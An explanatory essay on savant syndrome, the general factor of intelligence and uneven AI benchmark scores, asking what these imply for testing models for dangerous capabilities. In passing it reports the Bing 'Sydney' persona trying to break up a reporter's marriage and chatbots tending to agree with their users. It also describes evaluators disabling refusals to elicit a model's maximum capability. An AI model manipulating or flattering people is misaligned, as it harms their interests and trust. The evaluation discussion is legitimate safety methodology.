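# What uneven human abilities suggest about evaluating uneven AI capabilities

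## Savant skills, general ability and AI test scores: the basic ideas

Savant syndrome is a rare condition in which a person with a developmental disability or a brain injury has a skill that far exceeds their other abilities. Kim Peek (1951–2009), the American who inspired the film *Rain Man*, is probably the best-known case. According to Scientific American's *Inside the Mind of a Savant*, a profile of Peek in his fifties, he knew 9,000 books by heart and read a page in eight to ten seconds. When an interviewer mentioned being born on March 31, 1956, Peek replied in under a second that it was the Saturday of Easter weekend. But he could not button his clothes or explain many common proverbs, and when his father asked him in a restaurant to lower his voice, he took the request literally and slid down in his chair.

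Psychologists tested Peek in 1988 and measured his overall IQ at 87. Roughly one person in five scores lower. But his scores on the separate parts of the test ranged from superior to the level of intellectual disability, and the psychologists concluded that the overall score was not a valid description of his ability.

Some AI models have similarly uneven scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did very well in 2026 on public rankings for reasoning and coding. But *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports that it solved three of 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in an image, while three human volunteers averaged 96%. Newer models are uneven too. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 21 visual abilities, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first outright on 11 but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception. An *ability profile* is one person's or one model's pattern of strengths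 and weaknesses across many tasks.

One score in a profile can be a poor guide to the rest. Anyone who had heard only Peek's answer about Easter would have guessed badly about how he managed buttons, and his score of 87 would have been just as misleading about his memory for books. Such guesses can have serious consequences with AI, because a developer whose model excels at a chemistry exam, or fails at counting shapes, may have to judge from that result whether the model could help somebody build a weapon. Psychologists have studied the human version of this problem for more than a century, and it helps to know their vocabulary before asking how much of it applies to AI.

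### Savant skills

A savant skill is one far above a person's general level of functioning. It usually occurs alongside a developmental condition such as autism, or after a brain injury. Because the comparison is with the person's own level, the skill need not be remarkable in absolute terms. In *Savant Syndrome*, the psychiatrist Darold Treffert (2013) sorts cases into three grades on a scale he admits is subjective. The most common grade is "splinter skills", in which a person obsessively memorises licence plates, birthdays or bus timetables. *Talented* savants have a musical, artistic or other ability that also stands out among their peers. *Prodigious* savants have a skill that would count as genius in anyone. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* gives the example of Stephen Wiltshire, an autistic artist who draws minutely detailed cityscapes from memory.

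People easily confuse these two standards when they talk about AI. A model can be far better at chess problems than at anything else it does without being better at them than every human, and it can be better at them than every human while being just as good at other tasks.

According to Treffert, most savant skills are in music, art, calendar calculation (naming the weekday for a given date), mathematics, or mechanical or spatial tasks. Gifts for languages, unusual sensory discrimination and deep knowledge of a single field are less common. He says the skill always comes with a memory that is very deep but limited to the same narrow area. For some savants, including Peek, the memory itself is the skill.

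Congenital savant skills appear in early childhood, while acquired ones appear after injury or disease. One eight-year-old in Treffert's review began calendar calculating after surgeons removed the left hemisphere of his brain. The review also covers twelve patients with frontotemporal dementia, a degenerative disease of the front and sides of the brain, who developed exceptional skill in art or music.

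A German journal printed a case in 1783, but the description that shaped the field came in 1887 from John Langdon Down, the British doctor who gave his name to Down's syndrome. His *Mental Affections in Childhood and Youth* used the term "idiots savants", which people now consider offensive. Treffert proposed "savant syndrome" as a replacement in 1988. Treffert credits Down with coining the old term, but Down wrote that it "has been given", which suggests that others were already using it.

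One of Down's patients, a boy of about twelve, could multiply any two three-figure numbers as fast as Down could write them out. Yet he could not tell Down's name, despite having seen him almost daily for two and a half years. Another boy could recite Gibbon's history of the Roman Empire after reading it. While reading the third page, he had skipped a line, noticed, and gone back. Every time he recited that page afterwards, he skipped the same line and went back to correct it. Down called this retention of words without their meaning "verbal adhesion".

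A recall test would have given that boy a very high mark, and only the repeated slip revealed how he was doing it. Peek, by contrast, understood much of what he had memorised, which is unusual among savants, according to Scientific American. Two people can get nearly the same recall score and differ widely in comprehension.

### IQ, correlation and the general factor

An IQ test consists of shorter tests, such as defining words, doing arithmetic or copying a pattern with blocks. Testers scale the combined score so that the average is 100 and about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. *General ability* means a person's overall level across many such mental tests, and IQ is the usual summary of it.

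A summary like that is informative only if results on different tests tend to go together. Correlation measures how closely they do, from −1 (one score falls along a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both scores rise together along a straight line).

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in several subjects with their musical talent and their ability to tell two tones apart. Every correlation was positive. The highest was 0.83, between classics and French, and the lowest was 0.40, between musical talent and telling tones apart. Some correlations could have been negative, since an hour spent on Latin is an hour not spent at the piano. Psychologists call the pattern the *positive manifold*. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes how the psychologist John Carroll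 reanalysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies and found positive correlations among the tests in all of them. Some of those studies came from researchers who had denied that any general factor existed.

Even with correlations of this size, many people can have uneven abilities. Suppose that scores on two tests correlate at 0.5 and that both follow a bell curve. People who score two standard deviations above average on the first test are in roughly the top 2%. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread, equal to 15 points on the IQ scale.) Their average score on the second test will be one standard deviation above the overall average, but about one in eight of them will score below the overall average.

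The *general factor* summarizes the correlations between tests in a single dimension. In the simplest version, a statistician gives each test a weight and adds up the weighted scores, choosing the weights so that the total captures as much as possible of the differences between people across all the tests. A test's *loading* is how strongly its scores correlate with that total. Carroll found that the general factor accounted for around 40% of the variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ, and sometimes more. *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions Using Latent Profile Analysis* cites a range of 41% to 64%. The figure usually quoted is 40 to 60%.

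A simplified case makes that figure less mysterious. If a battery has *k* tests and every pair correlates at the same positive value *r*, the share of variance that the general factor carries is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

If every pair of ten tests correlates at about 0.33, the best single dimension accounts for 40% of the variation in scores. If the correlation is about 0.56, it accounts for 60%. Even if the tests did not correlate at all, it would still account for 10%, which is one test's share. The human figure therefore means that the tests in a battery overlap moderately and that around half of the variation is left over. Deary and colleagues divide that remainder between broad domains such as memory or speed, the specific skills in a single test, and error, which includes having a good day.

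The general factor can appear in test scores even if no single mechanism powers every mental task. Under the *sampling model*, which goes back to the psychologists Godfrey Thomson and Edward Thorndike, each test draws on many small mental processes. Any two tests share some of these processes, so their scores correlate even if no process is common to all tests. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes this explanation as largely ignored but hard to dismiss. Deary and colleagues treat the general factor as a solid statistical finding but say its cause is still a mystery.

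The general factor also describes how people in a group differ from one another. A few very unusual people barely change a correlation calculated over thousands, so the existence of savants like Kim Peek is compatible with the positive manifold. Researchers disagree about whether savants have low general ability or only do badly on the tests that measure it. Whether AI models' scores also yield a general factor is a separate question, because it concerns differences among models, not people.

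### Dissociations

A *dissociation*, in psychology, is when a person has one ability that is preserved or outstanding and another that is impaired. Scott Barry Kaufman's Scientific American article *Where do Savant Skills Come From?* describes an example from a study by Jonathan Sloboda and colleagues. They studied NP, an autistic man who lived in a residential home and had almost no speech. His IQ was about 60, and he could repeat only five digits in a row, yet he could learn a new, sonata-length piano piece in three or four hearings.

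A dissociation on its own may simply mean that the task the person manages is easier than the one they fail. Psychologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which one person has ability A but not B and another has B but not A. NP's case comes close to this. The researchers played him two unfamiliar piano pieces, one with a clear melody and one atonal, with no home key to organise the notes. They gave a professional pianist of similar age and experience the same pieces under the same conditions.

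NP played the melodic piece back almost perfectly after about 12 minutes. The pianist played the first eight bars well but then faltered, and none of the other professionals the researchers tested did even half as well as NP. On the third attempt at the atonal piece, the pianist could play the first 12 bars without a mistake, while NP was still making errors and, visibly distressed, refused to go on. The atonal piece had fewer notes and fewer simultaneous voices, so the amount of material doesn't explain his trouble with it. Nor was the piece harder for everyone, since the pianist didn't struggle with it as he did. NP's memory seems to have depended on the familiar structure of tonal music.

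The pianist had no impairment, so this is a mild example. Reading disorders are a starker one. Some savants have hyperlexia, which means they can read words aloud unusually early but understand nothing of what they read. Many people with dyslexia have the reverse difficulty and struggle to decode the words on a page that they would understand well if someone read it to them.

### Benchmarks and tests for dangerous capabilities

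A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents one with 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Most benchmarks instead use hard, increasingly specialised problems in fields such as mathematics or programming. A *narrow test* is a benchmark that samples one skill or one kind of question.

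The score depends on the counting rule as well as the model. Researchers may give credit for a correct answer on a single try, for at least one correct answer in several tries, or only if the model is right every time. A model that answers each question correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, scores 95% on a single try but gets four such questions in a row right only about 81% of the time. Kelly and colleagues use both lenient and strict rules to measure the best a model can do and how reliable it is.

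A *dangerous capability* is the ability to carry out, or materially help with, an activity that could cause severe harm, such as a major cyberattack. Testers can't let a model do the real thing, so they use stand-ins. They may build a simulated company network for the model to break into, write questions about laboratory procedures, or check whether novices do better at a harmless version of a task with the model's help. Each stand-in covers only part of the dangerous activity.

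The testers also run the model differently. In an ordinary benchmark, researchers often test a model as its developer released it. Someone testing for a dangerous capability wants to find the most the model can do for a determined user, and so may disable its trained refusals of harmful requests, give it software tools and let it try repeatedly. A model that succeeds at a task on 5% of attempts would score poorly on most leaderboards, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, and an attacker may need only one success.

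People also use the results differently. An ordinary benchmark ranks models against each other. In a dangerous-capability test, the developer compares the result with a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous capability at which it has committed to stronger safeguards. If the test overstates what the model can do, the developer adds safeguards it did not need, but understating it is a much more serious mistake because the developer may unknowingly release a dangerous capability to the public.

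## Three views of what savant skills imply for judging AI

No developer can test a model for every dangerous capability before releasing it. Suppose a new model scores very well in coding and mathematics, but nobody has checked whether it could help a novice carry out dangerous laboratory work. Until someone runs that test, the developer has to guess from those scores, and its guess will depend on how it thinks different abilities are related.

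People could draw at least three lessons from a case like Kim Peek's. One is that abilities are separate, so a developer can infer nothing about a model's laboratory skills from its coding score. Another is that abilities are strongly related and savants are rare exceptions, so a model that does well on most tests will probably do well on the next one. A third is that people and models are good at what they have practised, so the developer should look at the training data before the scores. Few researchers hold any of these views in a pure form. Much of the case for a common ability and much of the case for training come from the same essay, which leans only slightly towards training.

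### Abilities come apart, so developers must test each one

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, calls today's chatbots *savant systems*, meaning AI that is superhuman in some respects and well below ordinary adults in others. A chatbot can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but it also invents facts, tends to agree with whatever its user believes, and reproduces the biases in its training data. In February 2023, a pre-release version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on a persona named Sydney and tried to break up a reporter's marriage. Unlike chess programs, which excel at only one thing, savant systems handle many subjects and combine information from all of them, so Schneider counts them as general intelligences, as she does dogs and octopuses.

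Her list of deficits only loosely matches Peek's. He could not button his clothes, whereas a chatbot that flatters its user may be able to disagree. A developer concerned about safety can take some comfort from what a model cannot do, but much less from what it only tends not to do, since a determined user may find a way to make it behave differently.

Schneider mainly argues that AI could exceed humans at everything without ever matching a normal human across ordinary cognitive tasks, a stage she calls "strict AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Chatbots are already far ahead of people at some tasks, and she sees no reason why designers would "dumb down" those abilities to make one match a normal human. Anyone waiting for a humanlike model as the warning sign would therefore wait too long. In an interview with Big Think, she said the danger lies in savant-like systems linking together,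 which a developer could miss by testing each model alone.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) use Schneider's idea to build an argument about testing. They deny that anyone can rank all intelligent beings on one scale without making arbitrary choices. Building such a scale would require listing the kinds of task, deciding how much each should count, and combining the results. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, while another, about as reasonable, might give it a very different score. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens, and a system can have more or less of it in countless separate respects.

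Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". (*Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, credits the idea of strange intelligence to Chilson.) They expect AI to fail in different places from people because it runs on different machinery. Their main example is image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person would notice, yet cause a program that had labelled it correctly to get it badly wrong. Critics have taken this as proof that the program never understood what it was labelling, but in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that these programs responded consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general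 intelligence.

On this view, neither failing at something a child could do nor excelling on an IQ test shows how capable a model is in general. The point about failure may matter more for dangerous capabilities, because an absurd failure makes a model look harmless. Anyone who had seen only Claude Fable 5's attempts at visual puzzles would have badly underestimated its coding.

Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, reaches a similar position from experiments. Her article *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) describes how researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190 whatever the size of the kiwis. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse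 on problems with such additions, though the tests date from 2025 and those models are now old. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces the term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024, who probably had in mind an earlier paper about a "jagged technological frontier".

Mitchell also describes high scores that misled people. OpenAI's GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and far worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that it had already seen the earlier ones. A neural network described in a 2018 paper classified skin lesions very accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler. The human equivalent is Down's patient who remembered Gibbon's words without understanding them.

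Some researchers argue that not even humans have general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, point out that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since computer programs easily beat him. They say people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people's limited memory, time and attention let them handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Even if that is right, it matters little here, because a developer worried about weapons or cyberattacks is asking about tasks that humans already do. Skills might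 well go together within that small fraction even if they don't across all possible problems.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with Schneider about the shape of AI abilities, but they explain why "a significant portion" of autistic people, for which they give no figure, object to the word "savant". Others have often stereotyped autistic people as "idiot savants". Some evidence suggests that savant skills are more common among autistic people than in the general population, but people tend to overstate the link. Some savants are not autistic, and a highly intelligent autistic person with no significant cognitive deficit is not a savant. The label also presents a person's ability as a marvel attached to a misfortune. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Joseph Straus, who recommends treating such abilities as part of normal human variation, in which particular skills and interests can lead to extraordinary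 results. If Straus is right, savants are at one end of a continuum, and their abilities may be less cleanly separated than the label suggests.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case is weakest in its human evidence. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner, whose 1983 book *Frames of Mind* argued that people have a variety of specific intellectual abilities, and credit him with observing that different types of intellectual skill correlate poorly in humans. The positive manifold contradicts this, and even the weakest of Spearman's correlations was moderate.

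The mistake also weakens their argument that any single scale is arbitrary. Suppose two psychologists each build a battery of *k* tests, with no test in common, and every pair of tests correlates at the same value *r*. The total scores on the two batteries will then correlate at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With ten tests each and *r* = 0.33 between tests, the psychologists' overall scores correlate at 0.83, so they rank people in much the same order despite choosing entirely different tests. If the tests correlated at only 0.05, the result would be about 0.34, and the rankings would depend heavily on the choice of tests. How arbitrary a scale is therefore depends on the correlations, which have to be measured. Chilson and Schwitzgebel come close to conceding this when they write that a single scale sacrifices a huge amount of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions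 are weak".

Much of their argument still holds. They allow that IQ tests may track some wider capacity "in one species", and studying people cannot show how AI skills correlate. Mitchell avoids the problem because she accepts that one human skill often predicts similar ones and denies only that AI works the same way. A general factor that accounts for about half of the variation also allows for considerable unevenness within individuals. But ordinary people are not a precedent for abilities that vary independently, so the argument has to rest on evidence about AI.

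Someone who holds this view would tell the developer that it knows nothing yet about its model's laboratory skills and should run the test. But taken literally, the view would make the test useless, because a test for a dangerous capability only stands in for the dangerous activity. If success at one task were no guide to success at another, success in a mock experiment would be no guide to success in a real one. The view makes sense only if some skills do go together, though its defenders can reasonably insist that nobody should assume which ones without checking.

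### One common ability drives most scores

When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table in which the model led on nineteen diverse benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, tries to explain why new models improve on so many benchmarks at once if those benchmarks measure different things. ("Claudiness" is Epoch's joking name for a smaller pattern, typical of Anthropic's Claude models, discussed below.) The essay describes two possible worlds that would explain it. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. A developer can only raise that ability, which makes its model better at everything.

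The history of language models gives this some support. Early models learned to predict the next word in large amounts of barely filtered text, then beat specialised systems at one language task after another. More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). Models have improved at puzzles from a game Epoch AI has not disclosed, although developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. They also rebuild large software packages from scratch nearly as well in programming languages with little training data as in those with a lot.

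In a deep world, a developer can learn a great deal from an average. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model. A model rates as more capable if it scores well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as harder if capable models do badly on it. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out, researchers can then compare models that have never taken the same test. They can also work backwards from the index to a score. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to past results, which in its simplest form is

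expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *d*))).

Here *C* is the model's index value, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose index value equals the difficulty should score 50%. If its value is higher by 2/*a*, it should score 88%, even if nobody has tested it on that benchmark.

Someone who takes this view can accept everything in the Scientific American profile of Peek. His overall IQ described him badly, and psychologists remarked on that because an overall score describes most people much better. Insurers still use age to price life insurance even though some ninety-year-olds run marathons. The developer's model could be like Peek, but without a specific reason to think so, the developer should assume it is typical. That assumption looks even safer for AI than for people, because Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports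 a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks.

The argument from rarity has a gap, however. Savants are rare among people, but Schneider thinks every current chatbot is a savant system. Correlations between benchmarks could not disprove this, because they measure how models differ from one another. If all models were equally bad at counting shapes, the correlations among their other scores would be just as high. Researchers can see the shared weakness only by adding a different kind of test-taker. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) adds humans, most of whom find abstract visual puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single index can rank both people and models correctly.

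Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is probably the best example for those who believe in a common ability. The model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had not trained it on security-related tasks. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the skills were "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Anthropic's system card (2026) for the model uses the company's internal version of the Epoch index. According to *Claude Mythos #3*, a commentary on that document, the index followed a remarkably clear trend over time until Mythos rose above it, so the dangerous capability came with a jump in general capability.

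On this view, the developer should expect its model to be about as good at laboratory help as at everything else. If the model is near the top of the index, the developer should treat the dangerous capability as probably present until a test shows otherwise. This prediction is definite, but less precise than the formula makes it seem. Epoch AI needs other models' results on a benchmark to estimate *a* and *d*, so the index gives no expected score for a dangerous capability that nobody has yet built a test for.

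It is also hard to say how far a model is from a capability threshold. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, like the degrees on a thermometer, so a one-point gain may be a large improvement in one part of the scale and a small one in another. Anthropic's index is also least precise for the newest models, because few benchmarks are hard enough to challenge them. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* reports that the newer rate of progress on the index is 1.86 to 4.3 times the older one, depending on where the analyst places the break in the trend.

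### Skills follow training

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go, and it made no sense to ask it to do anything else. Epoch AI's essay uses it to illustrate the other possible world, which it calls "contingent", where models can have many unrelated abilities and developers have to work on each one separately. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them. The abilities then improve together, just as marks in Latin and chemistry would both rise at a school that hired a better teacher in every subject each year, even though better Latin teaching doesn't improve anyone's chemistry.

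Benchmark scores look roughly the same in the deep and contingent worlds, so the correlations can't decide between them. The essay's author finds a small clue in "Claudiness", the tendency of Claude models to do well at long computer tasks and badly at vision and advanced mathematics, relative to their overall level. This pattern fits what Anthropic was generally thought to be prioritising. If one ability governed everything, such focused work should not have left mathematics behind. The author admits that this is not very strong evidence. A better clue may be that developers spend heavily on simulated workplaces for particular industries, where models practise by trial and error and are rewarded for success (reinforcement learning). Developers would have less reason to pay for practice in one industry after another if skill spread freely between them. But they might also be paying for it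 because practice in one industry helps in the rest.

A related argument uses the psychologist Raymond Cattell's distinction between *crystallized intelligence*, which is stored knowledge and skill, and *fluid intelligence*, which is the ability to reason flexibly about new problems. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that training language models builds crystallized intelligence much more effectively than fluid intelligence. The models absorb so many patterns that they become skilled at a wide range of tasks, but their fluid intelligence remains very weak compared with that of humans who have similar skills. The post's author once expected that a model with human-level results on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, would be artificial general intelligence, but models now do very well on the SAT and are mediocre at plenty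 of other tasks. The author still doesn't think they are "just parrots", and sees a continuous scale from shallow pattern-matching to inventing new concepts on the fly.

The distinction helps explain why an exam that works well for people could mislead when a model takes it. In humans, stored knowledge is an excellent guide to general ability. *More than just 1 g* notes that among individual subtests, measures of crystallized intelligence have the highest loadings on the general factor. One proposed reason is that people use their fluid intelligence to acquire knowledge, so somebody with a huge vocabulary is probably a quick learner. A language model can get the same vocabulary from enormous amounts of text. Mitchell points out that tests designed for humans assume the test-taker has not memorised large parts of the internet. A vocabulary test could therefore be among the worst short measures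 of a model's general ability, even if it is among the best for people.

The post also presents evidence against its own argument. The amount of chess in models' basic training data has probably not changed much since 2023, but their chess has improved a lot. They play the negotiation game Diplomacy well without specialised training, and they do well on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles presumably new to them. A commenter on the post questioned the puzzle results. Gemini 3's written reasoning about one puzzle referred to colours, even though its input contained none, which suggests that the format was in its training data. GPT-5.5, the best performer at the time, also used $1.87 of computing per puzzle, while people can solve most of them at a glance. The post's author sees only about a 20% chance that weak fluid intelligence will seriously slow AI progress.

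Some of this disagreement is about definitions. *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence* defines a system's crystallized intelligence as how well it performs with very little thinking, and its fluid intelligence as how much better it performs when it can use its full capacity for thought. By that definition, a model that improves greatly when it reasons at length has a lot of fluid intelligence, but it could still be poor at learning from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which AI models repeatedly play a long, complicated board game. The models play reasonably well from the start but have so far improved little or not at all with experience.

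Some savants fit this picture easily. A person who obsessively memorises bus timetables will know a lot about buses, and nobody would expect that knowledge to help them fasten buttons. NP's piano memory worked for tonal music, a style he knew, but failed on the atonal piece. It is much less clear whether practice can also explain the skills of prodigious savants.

Someone who holds the training view would ask the developer what its model had practised. The LessWrong post predicts that progress will be fastest where developers can cheaply generate problems and check the answers automatically, as in programming and mathematics, and that medicine and experiments on living organisms will lag because data from the physical world are expensive. So a model with excellent scores in coding and mathematics might be much weaker at helping with laboratory work. That should not reassure the developer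 much, because models learn a good deal of biology from published text, and a company that trains a model to assist legitimate researchers may improve a dangerous skill along with a profitable one.

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post, attributes Mythos's hacking ability to deliberate reinforcement learning and doubts that a research breakthrough or scale was the main cause. This is an outsider's suspicion, and it conflicts with the account from Anthropic, which knows what it trained the model to do. But Anthropic did train Mythos to write code, and finding a security flaw in a program is a lot like finding any other bug. So even if Anthropic's account is right, Mythos is evidence that skill can spread to a closely related task, but it gives little reason to expect that training a model to code would make it a competent laboratory assistant.

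Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who observe that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. This doesn't help much in explaining the models' skill, because both may have reached a similar general level, or both companies may have trained on similar material.

### The questions of fact that divide them

Some of the disagreement is about people. If savants do badly on IQ tests mainly because the tests require speech or cooperation that they find difficult, their general ability may be higher than it looks, and they are weaker evidence that one ability can exist without others. If their general ability really is low, anyone who believes in a common ability has to explain how a prodigious skill can exist without it. How the skills arose also matters. Practice easily explains the skill of a calendar calculator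 who has spent years studying calendars. It is harder to explain the case of the eight-year-old in Treffert's review who began calendar calculating after surgeons removed half of his brain, at least without knowing how he spent the following months.

With AI, the main question is whether improvement spreads to tasks that developers did not train models on. Epoch AI has proposed giving models an unusual test whose answers have not leaked into their training data, and checking whether the scores follow general capability, as they should if improvement spreads. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make exceptions look more common than they are. Its undisclosed game avoids part of the problem, and the results favour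 some spread. But in August 2026 Epoch AI still considered it unclear how far improvement spreads, particularly to tasks where success is hard to verify.

Chess allows a more controlled version of the same test. *Trapped in the Past?* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) separates recall from reasoning by sorting positions by how close they are to those in the training data and evaluating models' moves with a chess engine. The LessWrong post suggests a harder test, a chess variant in which controlling the centre is a bad idea, so that a player who relies on ordinary chess habits will lose. The post acknowledges that people often fall into such traps too, so researchers would need to give humans the same game.

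Researchers could learn more by changing a model than by comparing finished ones. They could train it on a single skill and measure what happens to the rest, or try to remove one skill without affecting the others. If a developer could raise or remove hacking ability without changing other skills, it would be hard to believe that one common ability produced them all.

Those who emphasise training and those who call AI "strange" both expect uneven profiles, but they differ on whether anyone could predict them. If skills follow training, someone with full access to the training data should be able to predict where a model will be weak. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect surprises even then, because they think the strangeness also comes from how the models process information. A developer could check this today by writing down its predictions before testing a model.

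All three views leave open how closely a test resembles the dangerous activity it stands for. A model might pass every part of a simulated attack and fail at a real one because the testers left out something difficult, such as defenders who fight back. It might also carry out a real attack by a route the testers hadn't considered, despite failing the simulation.

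## How savant skills relate to general ability

In most studies of larger groups, autistic people who have a special skill tend to score higher on IQ tests than autistic people who don't. The size of that difference, and sometimes its direction, depends on what the researchers count as a skill and which test of general ability they use. Some individual cases, however, make savant skills look independent of general ability. NP, for example, had an IQ of about 60 but remembered a tonal piano piece better than professional pianists did.

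### How common special skills are in autism

Estimates of the share of autistic people with a special skill range from about 10% to 71%. The psychologist Bernard Rimland got the low figure from a postal survey of parents in 1978, and it became "an article of faith", according to *Extraordinary minds* (Marsa, 2016). The high figure comes from a 1996 study in which Isabelle Rapin asked the parents of 51 preschool children whether their child had an unusually good memory. Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014) compared these and other surveys and added their own in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*. Daniel and Menashe (2020) later studied a much larger group in *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*.

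| Study | Autistic people covered | What parents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rimland, 1978 | Children | Any "special abilities" | 10% |
| Rapin, 1996 | 51 preschoolers with average non-verbal IQs | Unusually good memory | 71% |
| Bölte and Poustka, 2004 | 254 people aged 6 to 49 | A current talent | 13% |
| Howlin and colleagues, 2009 | 93 people aged 21 to 55 | An outstanding skill or area of knowledge | 26% |
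| Meilleur and colleagues | 254 people aged 2 to 39 | A current or past talent | 63% |
| Daniel and Menashe | 2,744 children | A current talent, not counting memory | 26% |

A *relative* definition of talent compares a person's skill with their own general level, and an *absolute* definition compares it with other people's skill. A ten-year-old with an IQ of 50 who reads as well as most ten-year-olds has a relative talent but not an absolute one. All the studies in the table from 2004 onwards required a skill to meet both definitions. A skill could do so and still be far less exceptional than Kim Peek's, and most of the people who qualified probably belong at the "splinter skills" end of Treffert's scale.

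Definitions can't explain all of the variation. Bölte and Poustka used the same interview questions as Meilleur and colleagues, with an equivalent cut-off, and both samples contained 254 people. Yet Bölte and Poustka found talents in 13% of their sample, and Meilleur and colleagues in 63%. Meilleur and colleagues suggest that their figure is higher partly because they included talents that people had since lost, but they also report that only about 5% had lost all their talents, so this can't account for much. Their participants also had a higher average IQ, 87 against 73. Based on the link between IQ and talent in their data, a drop of that size would lower the 63% only to about 53%. The parents and interviewers in the two studies may have had different ideas of what is outstanding.

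Howlin and colleagues found 39 people with a talent, an exceptional score on part of an IQ test, or both, but this count has been reported as different percentages. Marsa gives roughly 40%, dividing by the 93 people whose parents answered the questionnaire. Meilleur and colleagues give 28.5%, dividing by all 137 people in the study. The 28.5% figure is probably too low because it counts people who missed one of the assessments as having shown nothing on it.

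### Parent-reported talents and IQ

Meilleur and colleagues drew their 254 participants from a Montreal clinic, where parents had answered questions about six kinds of talent. Memory was the most common, at 52.5%, followed by visuospatial skill at 32%. Reading, drawing, music and computation were each between 16% and 23%.

These talents clustered in the same people. If the six had been independent, about 86% of the group would have had at least one, instead of 63%. Age explains some of the clustering, since only 28% of children aged two to five had any talent, compared with 78% of people aged 14 or over. Parents who rated one skill generously may also have rated others generously. Still, *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* found a similar pattern in self-reports, where autistic people who listed more savant skills also rated their technical and spatial abilities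 more highly.

People with a talent also had higher IQs. They averaged about 90 on the Wechsler scales, the most widely used IQ tests, while people without a talent averaged about 80. (The paper gives these as 0.67 and 1.36 standard deviations below the population average.) On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test that needs almost no language, the averages were about 110 and 101. The talented group was more than five years older on average, but the link with IQ remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Each additional 15 points of Wechsler IQ raised the odds of having a talent by about 48%.

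Daniel and Menashe found a wider gap. The 712 children with a talent had an average IQ of 96, and the other children averaged 76. If scores in both groups follow bell curves, a randomly chosen child with a talent will have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen child without one about 70% of the time. The gap in non-verbal IQ was nearly as large (98 against 80), so language difficulties can't be the whole explanation.

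The definition of talent makes this result more convincing. A child counted as talented only if they were better at the skill than at other things, which is harder for a child who is good at everything. This requirement should have lowered the talented group's average IQ, yet their average was 20 points higher. However, the study relied on parents' reports and didn't test the children's talents. Parents may notice a skill more readily in a child who can show it off, and Daniel and Menashe acknowledge that the reports could overstate or understate the true number.

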